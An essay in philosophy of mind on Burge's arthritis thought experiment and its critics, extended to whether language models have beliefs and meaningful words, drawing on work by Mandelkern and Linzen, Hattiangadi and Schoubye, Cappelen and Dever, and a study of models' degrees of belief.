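Davidson, who had been wrong about arthritis himself, answered Burge in "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987). Until shortly before he wrote the paper, he had believed that arthritis was an inflammation of the joints caused by calcium deposits, and he didn't know that gout also counted as arthritis. When a doctor wrongly told him that he had gout, he believed that he had gout but did not believe that he had arthritis.

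Davidson imagines that he thinks arthritis must be caused by calcium deposits, while his friend Arthur knows what "arthritis" covers. Both tell a man named Smith that Carl has arthritis. On Burge's account, the two men express the same belief. Davidson disagrees, and asks us to suppose Smith then telephones a doctor who is trying to make a diagnosis. If Smith says only that both men believe Carl has arthritis, he may mislead the doctor. A careful Smith would add what Davidson thinks about calcium deposits. Davidson takes the need for this addition to show that the simple report was not quite right.

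Davidson anticipates the obvious reply that a report can be both true and misleading. He responds that the content of one belief depends on the contents of others, so there is no simple rule for reporting a single belief. But Smith's addition, "Davidson thinks arthritis must be caused by calcium deposits," creates a difficulty for him. It is a useful warning only if "arthritis" has its ordinary meaning there, in which case it attributes to Davidson a false belief about arthritis, as Burge would. Smith could instead have explained to the doctor that Davidson uses the word only for inflammations caused by calcium deposits, which would suit Davidson's account better. Since both warnings are natural, the telephone call doesn't favor either account.

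Davidson's larger worry is about self-knowledge. We normally know what we think without studying our own behavior. According to Burge, incomplete understanding is common, or even normal, for many of the words we use. Davidson infers that, if Burge were right, we would be wrong or confused about our own beliefs whenever we were wrong or confused about a word's public meaning. He thinks this is incompatible with what we know about self-knowledge.

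Davidson's treatment of another thought experiment in the same essay suggests a reply. Hilary Putnam had imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where a different liquid looks and behaves just like water and people call it "water". Davidson accepts that a person on Earth and her double on Twin Earth mean different things by the word, though neither could tell the liquids apart, but he denies that this stops either of them knowing what she thinks. Each can correctly say what she believes by using her own word, which we must then interpret correctly. Similarly, if the arthritis patient is asked what he believes about his thigh, he answers that he has arthritis in it, and on Burge's account that is what he believes. He can't correctly explain what arthritis is, but that is a more limited ignorance than not knowing what he thinks.

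Davidson agrees with Putnam that the circumstances in which we learned and used our words partly determine what they mean, but he denies that this puts meanings outside the head. He compares a thought to a sunburn, which is a condition of the skin even though it counts as a sunburn only because the sun caused it. A thought can likewise be a state of the person even though we identify it partly by its causes. A sentence that someone holds true only when they see the moon probably means something like "There's the moon." Davidson therefore looks to the speaker's own history with things in the world. Other people matter because a speaker, like Humpty Dumpty, can't mean something his listeners have no way of working out, but he need not mean what they would mean by the same words.

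Davidson still has to explain why the patient is willing to be corrected. He suggests that we often hold people responsible for knowing what their words mean, and so treat them as committed to claims they didn't intend to make. He also suggests that we encourage each other to conform because it helps communication. Both suggestions explain why the patient would change the way he talks, but they don't explain as well why he would change his mind about his thigh.

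### Shared concepts and private ones

If Davidson's false belief about calcium gives him a different concept from Arthur's, other differences of opinion should have the same effect. Wikforss points out that if one person thinks elms have dark-green oval leaves and another doesn't, they would be talking about different trees. Two doctors with different theories of what causes arthritis would be talking about different diseases. People could hardly ever share a thought, so they could hardly ever disagree about one.

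Akeel Bilgrami, who also rejects Burge's account, answers this problem in *Belief and Meaning* (1992) by arguing that content is local. A person's full concept of arthritis reflects everything she believes about it, and probably nobody else's matches it exactly. But when we explain a particular action, we draw on only a few of those beliefs. If Davidson and Arthur each open a jar for Carl because they think he has arthritis in his hands, their views on calcium are irrelevant to why they did it, so an explanation can attribute the same belief to both.

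This restores much common ground, but it helps least where people disagree about the point on which their concepts differ. If Davidson and Arthur argue over whether gout is a form of arthritis, the belief about calcium becomes relevant. Their local concepts then differ, and what looked like a disagreement about gout turns out to be two men using a word differently. Some arguments are like that, but it is less plausible that Davidson and his doctor could not have disagreed about arthritis if they had discussed the matter.

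Tim Crane argues in *All the Difference in the World* (1991) that the patient has the same concept in both communities, and that it covers ailments of the thigh as well as of the joints. His belief about his thigh is therefore true in both. In the actual community, he also falsely believes that "arthritis" is the right English word for his ailment. Crane thus attributes to him a deviant meaning and a false belief about a word, rather than a false belief about a disease.

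Crane's account explains why the two patients behave alike, since they have the same thought about their thighs and go to the doctor because of it. It has more trouble explaining why the patient then asks what else might be wrong. If he already had a true belief about the problem with his thigh and lacked only its name, he would have no need to ask. Crane could answer that the patient has lost confidence in that belief because he has just learned that doctors don't recognize a single disease of joints and thighs, so he wonders whether he has such a disease. That is possible, but this reply attributes to the patient more complicated reasoning than Burge does.

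### How literally should we take belief reports?

Other critics accept that it is natural to say the patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh, but they deny that this tells us exactly what he believes. Kent Bach, in *Do Belief Reports Report Beliefs?* (1997), argues that the words after "that" in a belief report describe what someone believes without necessarily specifying it. Pitt applies a similar thought to Burge. We usually report beliefs to predict what people will do, and a rough report is often good enough. The patient's wife may only need to convey that he is worried about his leg and is going to see a doctor. Her report can count as true for that purpose without being literally true. Pitt argues that in every case of the kind Burge needs, there is a reason not to take the report at face value.

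This is a real weakness in Burge's case, because he relies heavily on ordinary reports. But he preferred literal interpretation only other things being equal, and the critics still have to show that misunderstanding is enough to override that preference. If any misunderstanding were enough, very few of our reports about other people would be literally true. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, instead challenges the scope of the argument. He denies that the thought experiment shows that the truth of *all* belief reports depends on facts about the believer's society.

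Brian Loar tried to keep what is right on both sides by arguing, in "Social Content and Psychological Content" (1988), that a belief has two kinds of content. Its social content is what we report with a "that" clause, and it depends on what the words mean in the community. Its psychological content depends on how the person conceives of things. Davies (2009), in *Narrow content in the philosophy of mind*, classes Loar's psychological content as a matter of conceptual role, meaning how a belief is connected to perception, other beliefs and behavior. On Loar's view, the beliefs of Burge's two patients differ in social content, but the patients act the same way because their beliefs have the same psychological content.

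Loar supports the distinction with the example of Paul, who wrongly thinks that "cat" names two different kinds of animal and so has two concepts for one word. When Paul says, "I like cats," his listeners, who don't know about his mistake, report that he likes cats. Loar accepts that their report is true, but it doesn't show which of the two concepts Paul had in mind. Two beliefs that we would report in the same words can play quite different roles in Paul's thinking, so Loar concludes that the report leaves out his psychological content.

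Pitt gives a stranger version of the case. His character Paul thinks that some cats are really giant salamanders that imitate cats, and he suspects that his neighbor owns one. When Paul sees it in the neighbor's yard, he mutters that the cat is stalking crickets again. His aunt Lydia overhears him and reports that Paul believes there is a cat in the neighbor's yard. On Loar's account, Paul's one belief then has the social content that there is a feline mammal in the yard and the psychological content that there is a feline amphibian there. Paul knows that nothing can be both a mammal and an amphibian. Pitt thinks a theory is mistaken if it gives a single belief two contradictory contents.

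Loar's defenders can reply that one content is what the public report commits Paul to, while the other explains his behavior. The objection is more damaging if both are supposed to be what Paul *believes*, since there are then two answers to whether his belief is true. The arthritis patient raises a milder version of the same problem. The social content of his belief that he has arthritis in his thigh is false, but his own conception of the disease may fit the ailment well enough.

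It is also debatable how much Loar's objection weakens Burge's argument. *Les expériences de Burge et les contenus de pensée* (1992) agrees with Loar that the arthritis case, as it stands, affects only everyday reports of attitudes and not the contents that cognitive psychology deals with. But it also argues that Burge can avoid this objection by adopting a "quotational" theory of thought, roughly one on which the word itself is part of what a person thinks.

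### Does the argument depend on a special kind of error?

Unlike most of Burge's critics, Wikforss grants that the patient has the ordinary concept of arthritis and is wrong to think he has it in his thigh. But she denies that his double in the other community believes anything different.

Wikforss's objection starts from Burge's own statement that the patient must misunderstand or misapply the notion of arthritis, and that "an ordinary empirical error appears not to be sufficient". An empirical error is a mistake that medical research could correct. Burge needs more than this because, if it is simply a medical theory that arthritis affects only the joints, the community that applies the word to thighs may have a different theory about the same disease. Wikforss imagines that this community has more advanced medicine, and that its doctors may have found that a virus which causes the inflammation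 in the joints also inflames the ligaments. In that case "arthritis" means the same in both communities and the two patients have the same belief, so there is no difference in belief for the community to explain.

So Burge seems to need the claim about joints to be true because of what "arthritis" means. Quine had argued that no sharp line separates truths of meaning from truths of fact, and Burge says he agrees. He therefore proposes a modest test, on which the patient's error counts as conceptual because we would settle it by looking in a dictionary or asking competent speakers, not by ordinary investigation. Wikforss thinks this test is too modest. Dictionaries record what we currently believe as well as what we mean, and an editor may revise an entry because medicine has advanced. A difference between two communities' dictionaries therefore doesn't show that they have different concepts.

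Sawyer defends Burge by arguing that Wikforss confuses what the people in the story can know with what is true in it. The patient's neighbors may be unable to rule out that arthritis occurs in thighs. But Burge stipulates that their word correctly applies only to ailments of the joints, while the other community's word applies more widely. Because the two words are true of different things, they can't have the same meaning, whatever anyone in the story has discovered.

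Wikforss had anticipated something like this. She argues that if Burge were merely stipulating how a possible language works, he couldn't also appeal to our intuitions about English. Her argument has some force for the names of diseases, since science has often changed which conditions they cover. Sawyer's strongest support comes from more ordinary words. She mentions someone who applies "sofa" to overstuffed armchairs as well as to sofas. We would say that this person only partly grasps the concept. It is hard to think of a discovery about furniture that would prove him right, and a community that called both things "sofas" would surely just be using the word more broadly. If so, cases of the kind Burge needs do exist, even if arthritis was not the safest example.

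Burge also has an argument that doesn't rely on misunderstanding. In "Intellectual Norms and Foundations of Mind" (1986), he describes a man who knows how people use "sofa" and can pick out sofas reliably. The man begins to suspect that sofas are works of art or religious objects, and that everyone is wrong to think they are for sitting on. He proposes sensible tests of his theory, and it turns out to be false. Burge then imagines a physically identical man in a place where the objects that look like sofas really are works of art or religious objects, and most would collapse under a person's weight. Sawyer calls these objects "safos". The first man is wrong about sofas, but the second man is right when he expresses his doubts, because they are about safos.

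Neither man misunderstands a word. Sawyer concludes that externalism rests on the more general principle that a concept depends partly on the things it refers to and not only on what the thinker believes about them. Sorgiovanni, in *Wittgensteinian content-externalism*, likewise denies that social externalism depends on an incomplete grasp of one's own concepts. However, the sofa case gives less support to the specifically social part of Burge's view, because the two places contain different objects as well as different linguistic habits. Burge himself says in the 1986 article that social practices are often not the final arbiter of what someone thinks.

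*Perfect Thinkers, Perfect Speakers and Internalism about Thought Content* (Angelova-Elchinova, 2023) describes Wikforss's 2004 reply that Sawyer's principle is ambiguous. The principle can't mean that a concept changes whenever there are different things for it to apply to, because "sofa" could still mean what it means here in a world where all sofas were made of leather. If it means instead that our word "sofa" would not apply to the objects in the second man's world, it is true, but someone still has to show that the word would not apply. Wikforss suspected that any argument for this would rely on incomplete understanding again, and she found it strange to suppose that we don't fully understand our own thoughts.

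Angelova-Elchinova accepts all of this for the sake of argument and says that we should tolerate incomplete understanding. The alternative is to say that people can't think with a concept until they have mastered it and always apply it correctly. Hardly anyone could meet that standard for "arthritis", "elm" or "contract". She calls someone who could a perfect speaker, and thinks that we have little in common with such a person. This argument is persuasive against a strict requirement of mastery, but weaker against Wikforss's suggestion that the patient has the concept because he uses the word correctly most of the time.

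### Charity's verdict and Burge's

Wikforss's suggestion is close to the principle of charity. Because the patient makes many true judgments about arthritis, an interpreter has a reason to keep the word's ordinary meaning and accept one error about his thigh. Charity can therefore lead to Burge's verdict. But when a speaker uses a word differently from other people, Davidson tends to apply charity by reinterpreting the word, while Burge tends to keep the ordinary meaning and accept the error.

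| What the speaker says | Davidson's tendency | Burge's tendency |
|---|---|---|
| A friend with a clear view calls a ketch a "yawl" | He means something else by "yawl" and is right about the boat | He means yawl and is wrong about what yawls are |
| The patient says he has arthritis in his thigh | He has a somewhat different notion from the doctor's | He means arthritis and is wrong about where it occurs |
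| A man asks for more "orangutan" at breakfast | He means a fruit drink | He means a fruit drink |

The yawl example shows the difference best, because both interpreters can agree about where the friend thinks the smaller mast is. Davidson's interpreter relies on the friend's clear view of the boat. Burge's interpreter gives more weight to the fact that the friend speaks English, knows a fair amount about boats and would take back the remark if a sailor corrected him. On this reading, the friend has a false belief about yawls, which has led him to a false belief about this boat.

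These verdicts reflect a disagreement about whether an individual's language or the public language is more basic. Argumenta's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (2017) explains that, for Davidson, the idiolect, or one speaker's language, is basic, and a public language such as English is an abstraction from many overlapping idiolects. The community's use of "arthritis" is then useful evidence about what the patient means, but it doesn't determine what he means. For Burge it partly does, so an interpreter has to know which community's word the patient is using, as well as what he says and what is wrong with his leg.

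## Do language models have beliefs and meanings that could be mistaken?

Burge's patient could be wrong about arthritis because he had beliefs and his word "arthritis" meant arthritis. Some philosophers deny that language models have either beliefs or meanings. If they are right, the chatbot that told a man he had arthritis in his thigh muscle produced a string of letters that he took for a diagnosis, without believing a falsehood or using a word with an unusual meaning.

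### Inheriting a word from the community

A model learns the word "arthritis" from text and has never had, seen or treated an inflamed joint. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the word may still refer to arthritis when the model uses it, because that use traces back to doctors and patients who wrote about real joints. On an externalist view of meaning, this causal connection may be enough for the word to refer.

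Their example is Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke reads a one-sentence article, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and repeats the sentence to someone. Kurt Gödel proved this, not Peano. Luke's only belief about Peano is false, and he couldn't tell Peano from anyone else. But his false statement is still about Peano, because he got the name from people who used it for Peano. A model that got the name from its training text seems to be in much the same position.

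Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, call the principle behind this example "weak deference". Under weak deference, a word has its conventional meaning in someone's use if that person acquired it by interacting with a community that used it with that meaning. They prefer a stricter condition from Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, which we can call strong deference. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the people he got it from. If he hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark, he isn't talking about the emperor when he uses it for the aardvark.

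The two conditions have different consequences for the chatbot's diagnosis.

| Condition on meaning | What the model's "arthritis" means | The claim about the thigh |
|---|---|---|
| Weak deference | Arthritis | False |
| Strong deference, if the model intends to follow doctors' usage | Arthritis | False |
| Strong deference, if the model intends something else by the word | Possibly some wider condition | Possibly true |
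| Strong deference, if the model has no such intentions | Nothing | Neither true nor false |

Under weak deference, a model can easily be wrong about arthritis, but deviant meaning is almost impossible. Anyone who learned a word from a community, including the owner of the aardvark, would have to mean what the community means by it. That can't be right for people, so weak deference needs some restriction even if models do inherit meanings.

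Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, also objects that a bare causal history can't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Wherever people have used "water" of H2O, oxygen was present too, so the word's history involves both equally. The same problem arises for "arthritis". Every inflamed joint that a doctor has called arthritis was also a case of tharthritis, the wider condition in Burge's imagined community, so the word's history fits both meanings.

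A defender of Mandelkern and Linzen could add that the training text records doctors refusing to apply "arthritis" to a sore muscle. Ostertag considers a similar defense for "water", with chemists as the experts. He replies that even chemists use the word in different senses, since a chemist who wants a warm water bath is less strict about its composition than one running an experiment sensitive to isotopes. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to the right class of uses, and it is hard to explain how they do so without mentioning their beliefs or intentions. "Arthritis" also has a strict clinical use and a looser one in public health, and both are in the training text. Weak deference may therefore give a model's word a public meaning without determining which one.

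### Could a model intend to follow our usage?

Mandelkern and Linzen anticipate the objection that an intention is required. They reply that the intention would have to be very slight, since many speakers couldn't state it if asked, and that it might be no more than a general intention to belong to a linguistic community. They leave open whether models have one.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a general intention is not enough. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would judge her statement false, even though everyone around her could see a cricket bat. Her intention settled which kind of bat she was talking about. That intention can be implicit, meaning that she has two concepts that go with the word "bat" and one of them led her to speak.

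They give several reasons for denying that models have even implicit intentions. A model's tokens often don't match words or other units of meaning. The token for "bat" has the same numerical code whichever kind of bat the writer meant. Models with the same architecture can also learn from protein structures or brain scans, so nothing in the design indicates that a model's numbers stand for language. And because developers train models to predict tokens, any beliefs they have would be about which tokens go together.

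The argument about "bat" is the most specific of these, but it is true only of the first step of processing. Mácha, who is sceptical about what models represent, notes in *Language Without Propositions* (2026) that models then adjust each word's internal representation according to the words around it. "Bat" can therefore have one representation in a sentence about caves and another in a sentence about cricket. The argument from training is an instance of the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner describe. The other two reasons show that neither the architecture nor the tokens supply meaning by themselves, which few externalists would dispute.

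Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a stronger point when they ask for positive evidence of an intention. Chatbots' behavior provides some evidence of this kind. A medical chatbot does its job badly if its use of "arthritis" comes to differ from doctors' use, so its developers have good reason to make it follow medical usage and adjust when someone points out a mistake. If deference requires only a disposition to do this, a chatbot can share our concept of arthritis even though it has no joints, much as a person blind from birth can share the concept of red.

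The chatbot's job also matters because it could affect what its internal states have the function of tracking. A program that only has to continue text can succeed by tracking which words tend to follow which, but one that has to advise patients fails when it gets their illnesses wrong. Some of its internal states could therefore acquire the function of tracking illnesses, and they would be mistaken when they misrepresented a patient's illness.

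If models do lack these intentions, we still have to explain why their output seems to make sense. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare the output to an ant's trail that happens to look like an English sentence. A passer-by gives the trail a meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "ersatz" meaning. The man with the sore thigh would be doing the same with his diagnosis. He could still form a false belief from it, but the false claim would be one he had read into the text.

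### Names that models invent

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe a position between these two. A photocopied page from a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, although the photocopier has no thoughts about him. The copy's meaning is derivative because it comes from the page the biographer wrote. They argue that a model's new sentences can also have derivative meaning, provided that the model reuses meaningful words and reliably combines them into intelligible sentences because its training text was intelligible. "Barack Obama was born in 1564" would then be meaningful but false, even if nobody had written it before. The claim about the thigh would be too, and the model would not need to believe either one.

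Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistical patterns that usually accompany intelligible text. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. But this is very close to Burge's thought experiment about two patients. An externalist can say that the two models, like the patients, differ in what they mean or believe because their communities use words differently, even though they are internally alike. The example is therefore not a problem for anyone who already accepts Burge's conclusion.

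Lederman and Mahowald's own worry about derivative meaning comes from names a model invents. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name and give true facts about the person. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, sat on the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him in the training text, so the model had no reference to inherit. In a harder version of the task, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and describes them. Lederman and Mahowald expect models to succeed at this, but they assume it for the sake of argument without testing it.

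Someone who thinks that models are like photocopiers could look for a human intention elsewhere. Lederman and Mahowald consider four places:

- The people who rate a model's answers in post-training have intentions, but models that haven't had this training also seem to produce meaningful text.
- So do the model's creators, but two teams could build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one of the two wrote meaningful text.
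- The user who writes the prompt may intend the new name to refer to someone, but a random process could have produced the same prompt.
- A reader can interpret the name, but a reader can also interpret words that the wind has blown into the sand.

They find the appeal to readers the most promising of these, and it is quite strong in the Robespierre case. The description contains so many facts that a reader could work out who it fits without supposing any intention behind it. But attributing an intention to the model better predicts what it will say next. If the model meant Robespierre, it should give his birthplace when someone asks where Marion Starlight was born, even though the description never mentioned it.

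Lederman and Mahowald connect this to interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs, desires and intentions is to be well explained and predicted as having them. An interpretationist could count success with invented names as evidence that models have intentions. One conversation with GPT-4 is weak evidence, but the point matters for deviant meaning because a model that can give a new word a meaning might also give an old word a new one, whereas a photocopier can only pass on existing meaning.

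### Do hallucinations show that nobody is there to be wrong?

Mácha argues that models hallucinate because they have no proper way to represent propositions, which are what whole sentences state and what can be true or false. Models represent tokens and the relations between them, so on his view truth can't guide what they write. He distinguishes this "truth representation problem" from the "truth source problem", which is that nobody reliably marks the true statements in the training text. Solving one would not solve the other. For example, a model trained only on truths could still recombine them into falsehoods.

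Part of his evidence comes from attempts to edit single facts in a model. In one case he cites, researchers corrected a model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. After the correction, the model was less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. If the model had stored the two facts separately, changing one should not have affected the other.

Mácha then draws on Davidson's view that an interpreter can find mistakes only in a speaker who is mostly right. Mácha thinks that models produce so many falsehoods that the principle of charity becomes "untenable", and he concludes that we can't interpret them as rational agents in Davidson's sense. On this account, a model that hallucinates isn't mistaken about the world.

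The evidence about editing supports a weaker conclusion than this. Mácha accepts that models represent simple propositions, each spread over a vast number of vectors (the lists of numbers that a model computes with). He objects that the representations are entangled, and would like each simple proposition to have its own vector. Entanglement explains why corrections have side effects, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to correct, since people's beliefs also depend on one another.

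His use of charity depends on how often models are wrong, but he gives a conceptual argument instead of counting their errors. The strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested could reliably produce most of the facts even without intermediate reasoning, so their failures fell well short of massive falsity. Davidson's requirement also applies subject by subject. A model that is mostly right about arthritis can have a false belief about it, even if it invents many court cases or book titles.

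### The charge of bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished a liar, who cares about the truth enough to hide it, from a bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. Critics of chatbots have adopted the term because developers train models to write plausible text. Mácha sees a likeness between models and bullshitters, but argues that a bullshitter understands the standard he ignores and could speak truthfully if he wished, while a model has no concept of truth and so can't disregard it.

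*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025) defends the opposite view, that ChatGPT has beliefs, goals and the rest of a mental life. Cappelen and Dever point out that many philosophers require very little for having the concept of truth. A speaker only needs to recognize that "Snow is white" is true just in case snow is white, which ChatGPT can do. They also argue that a model can acquire the aim of telling the truth from its training. Training strengthens the settings that score well and weakens the others, somewhat as evolution preserves useful traits, and most of the people who wrote the training text were trying to say true things.

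The reply about the concept of truth is convincing, but the one about the aim needs more support. Pretraining rewards a model for matching its training text, so a popular myth scores as well as a fact if people write it as often. Post-training that favors honest answers is a better reason to attribute the aim, although the raters can only reward what looks true to them. Cappelen and Dever also quote ChatGPT's statement that it always tries to be accurate, but this is weak evidence, since a model trained to sound helpful would write this whether or not it had the aim.

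The charge that language models produce bullshit is not evidence that they lack beliefs. A politician who says whatever suits the audience may still have definite beliefs about the budget. At most, the charge shows that what a model writes is a poor guide to what it believes.

### Too many errors, too severe, too strange

Cappelen and Dever discuss three arguments that a model's failures show it has no mind. Their examples come from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed, but the arguments can be made about any model that fails often enough.

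One argument against language models having beliefs is that they make too many errors. In one test, an early ChatGPT model solved 1 percent of simple block-stacking puzzles, while people solved 78 percent. In another, GPT-4 answered 79 percent of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33 percent when given the mother and asked for the son. Cappelen and Dever reply that eight-year-olds contradict themselves and make things up all the time, yet nobody doubts that they have beliefs. They add that an overall success rate depends on who picks the tasks. An eight-year-old is very good at planning how to eat a candy bar, and every adult would fail at some planning problems.

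This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a low score that a model has no beliefs. But it also limits what anyone can infer from a high score, since the people who build a model can pick the tasks too. The useful measure is how much the model gets right about the subject of the supposed belief.

The second argument is that the errors are *too severe*. Someone who thinks the capital of Missouri is St. Louis rather than Jefferson City has made an ordinary mistake, but someone who answers "Grilled cheese sandwiches" probably hasn't understood the question. When asked for the record for crossing the English Channel on foot, ChatGPT generated an answer naming a Dave Yeates, who supposedly walked across the seabed at low tide in 1975 in about five hours. Immediately afterwards, it generated the statement that crossing the Channel on foot was impossible.

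Cappelen and Dever answer that a wild remark stops being evidence against understanding once we can explain it. The question about the record presupposes that someone has walked across, so no direct answer is true, and a model with a compulsion to answer would have to make one up. This explanation is reasonable, but it assumes that the model has mental states, which is the claim it is meant to defend. It would be more persuasive if it were tested, for example by checking whether the model stops inventing walkers when the user tells it that it may reject the question.

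They do have evidence of this kind for another example. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer must ferry a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river in a boat with room for only one of them. ChatGPT gave the usual long solution even when the boat could hold everything. When they told it to read carefully and not to assume that it knew the puzzle, it answered that everything should go in the boat. An instruction that would help an inattentive student also helped the model, so a performance failure is the better explanation.

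The last argument is that the errors are too strange, because models fail at easy things under good conditions. We forgive a mistake about the height of a tree in fog, but not on a clear day. Cappelen and Dever respond that what is normal for us may not be normal for a model. People reliably see a hollow mask as a face that bulges outwards, because human vision developed in a world where most objects do, and we don't conclude from this that people can't see. A model's training may likewise determine which conditions count as normal for it.

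This is the weakest of their replies, because if every strange failure is attributed to abnormal conditions, no failure could count against a model. The reply works only if someone can say in advance which conditions are abnormal, which is sometimes possible. For example, people write about Tom Cruise's mother mostly in articles about Tom Cruise, so one could have predicted that a model would do worse when asked who her son is than when asked who his mother is. Such predictions have to come from studying how models learn.

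Cappelen and Dever don't think just anything has beliefs. They exclude ELIZA, an early chatbot, because its abilities were narrow and inflexible. Their replies show that a model could have beliefs despite its failures, but someone still has to show that attributing beliefs explains what models do.

### Testing whether one belief predicts many answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, can predict how a model responds to many different questions about the same case. They tested nine models in three domains, with 500 cases in each:

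- In the medical domain, the model read a patient's profile from a US health survey and had to judge whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
- In the game of Werewolf, it read the transcript from one player's point of view and had to judge whether another player was secretly a werewolf.
- In the scientific domain, it read about a survey experiment and had to judge which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

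Each model produced 16 outputs for every case. Three were reports of how likely the event was: a numerical probability, a choice among five ranges of probability, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 covered four levels of caution, each presented in three ways. For instance, the model might have to screen anyone with at least a 20 percent chance of disease, treat a missed case as four times as bad as a needless test, or consider a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. Someone who maximizes the expected result would make the same decision in all three versions.

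The statistical model assumes that each case has a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the degree of belief. If *p* is the probability that the language model says yes to a particular question, then

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β × log(*z* / (1 − *z*)), with β greater than 0.

Here *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of a yes, and *z* / (1 − *z*) is the odds of the event according to the belief. Because β is positive, a stronger belief makes a yes more likely. Together, α and β determine the belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β alone determines how sharply its answers switch around that point. Suppose β is 2 and a model is equally likely to recommend screening or not when it believes the probability of disease is 20 percent. At a belief of 33 percent, the odds of disease are twice as high, so the odds of a yes are four times as high, and the model recommends screening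 80 percent of the time. If β were 10, it would do so more than 99.9 percent of the time.

Smolin and Wilder gave each question its own α and β but used one *z* for all 16 outputs on a case. They set the scale by assuming that a model's numerical reports average to *z*. After fitting the formula on some cases, they worked out *z* for new cases from the three reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also predicted the reports from the decisions.

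For the most capable models, the formula's predictions reached a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95, where 1 means every pair of cases is in the right order and 0.5 is chance. They explained 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the outputs. They remained accurate for ways of posing the decision, and for whole domains, that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula. Asking for a single numerical probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. A version with two hidden numbers did no better than the version with one.

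Weaker models did much worse. Their decisions followed *z* only loosely, and the wording of the question affected them more. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently. Smolin and Wilder still think it can be useful to say that these models have degrees of belief, as long as we don't assume that they hold them as exact probabilities.

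For an interpretationist, the results for the strong models are good evidence of belief. They also answer part of the argument from hallucination, because a system that just babbled wouldn't bet in line with the probabilities it had reported in a separate exchange. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that others can accept the results but deny that they are about belief. A simple kidney-risk calculator with a rule for each decision would fit the formula perfectly. An interpretationist can reply that we don't need beliefs to explain the calculator, because the calculator's own formula is just as short and predicts just as well, whereas nobody has such a short formula for a large language model.

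The coherent behavior in the study is evidence that a model believes something, but it doesn't show whether an error is a false belief or a deviant meaning. All 16 medical questions use the words "chronic kidney disease". If a model took these words to cover a wider range of kidney problems, its reports, decisions and bets could be just as consistent, and the hidden number would measure its belief about that wider condition. The questions also concern cases described in the prompt, whereas a claim about where arthritis can occur draws on what the model learned in training.

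### Who would hold the belief?

A person with a false belief about arthritis keeps it from one conversation to the next. A language model may run thousands of conversations at once on the same weights, and the answers in them can conflict. The believer might be the model as a set of weights, or the model in one conversation.

Smolin and Wilder tested how much this matters in two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For 30 cases in each domain, they had the model reason about the case five times, then continued each piece of reasoning five times and asked for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers to the same case came from which piece of reasoning the model started from. In a further test, an observer could predict a model's answers fairly well from a different piece of reasoning about the same case, but was usually better at predicting answers that followed the same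 piece.

Both the weights and the individual conversation therefore have some claim to be what holds the belief. The weights explain why separate conversations tend to agree, and the text of a conversation explains much of why they differ. If a chatbot tells nearly everyone that muscles can get arthritis, the error belongs to the weights. If it reaches that conclusion in one conversation, after a few unlucky words early in its reasoning, and keeps to it until the end, it is more natural to attribute the belief to that conversation alone. If we attributed it to the weights too, we would have to say that they held contradictory beliefs whenever another conversation reached the opposite conclusion.

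Some philosophers propose a third candidate, the persona, a character that the model adopts. The same weights can answer as a careful doctor or as a quack, and the quack may be consistently wrong about arthritis across conversations. Smolin and Wilder mention this possibility, but their experiment doesn't test it. Murray Shanahan and his colleagues describe chatbots as playing roles, partly to avoid attributing human psychology to them. Cappelen and Dever object that this description does attribute human psychology to them, since an actor needs beliefs about the part and a plan for playing it. A model that plays a quack well has to keep track of what the quack would get wrong, so the quack may have a false belief about arthritis in the thigh while the model has a true one.

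## How does a false belief differ from a guess or a slip?

Suppose three students write in an exam that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Anna has always thought so. Ben has no idea and writes down the Australian city he has heard of most often. Carla knows that the capital is Canberra, but she is in a hurry and writes the first name that comes to mind. Only Anna has a false belief about the capital. Ben has guessed, and Carla has made a slip.

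If language models can have beliefs, a model that diagnoses arthritis in a thigh muscle could be in the position of any of these students. An interpreter can't tell which from the diagnosis alone, so they have to check how the model answers under other conditions.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence, a person's knowledge of a language, and performance, their use of it. Someone who loses track of a long sentence and ends it ungrammatically hasn't forgotten the grammar of English. Tiredness, distraction and limited memory can make a competent speaker perform badly.

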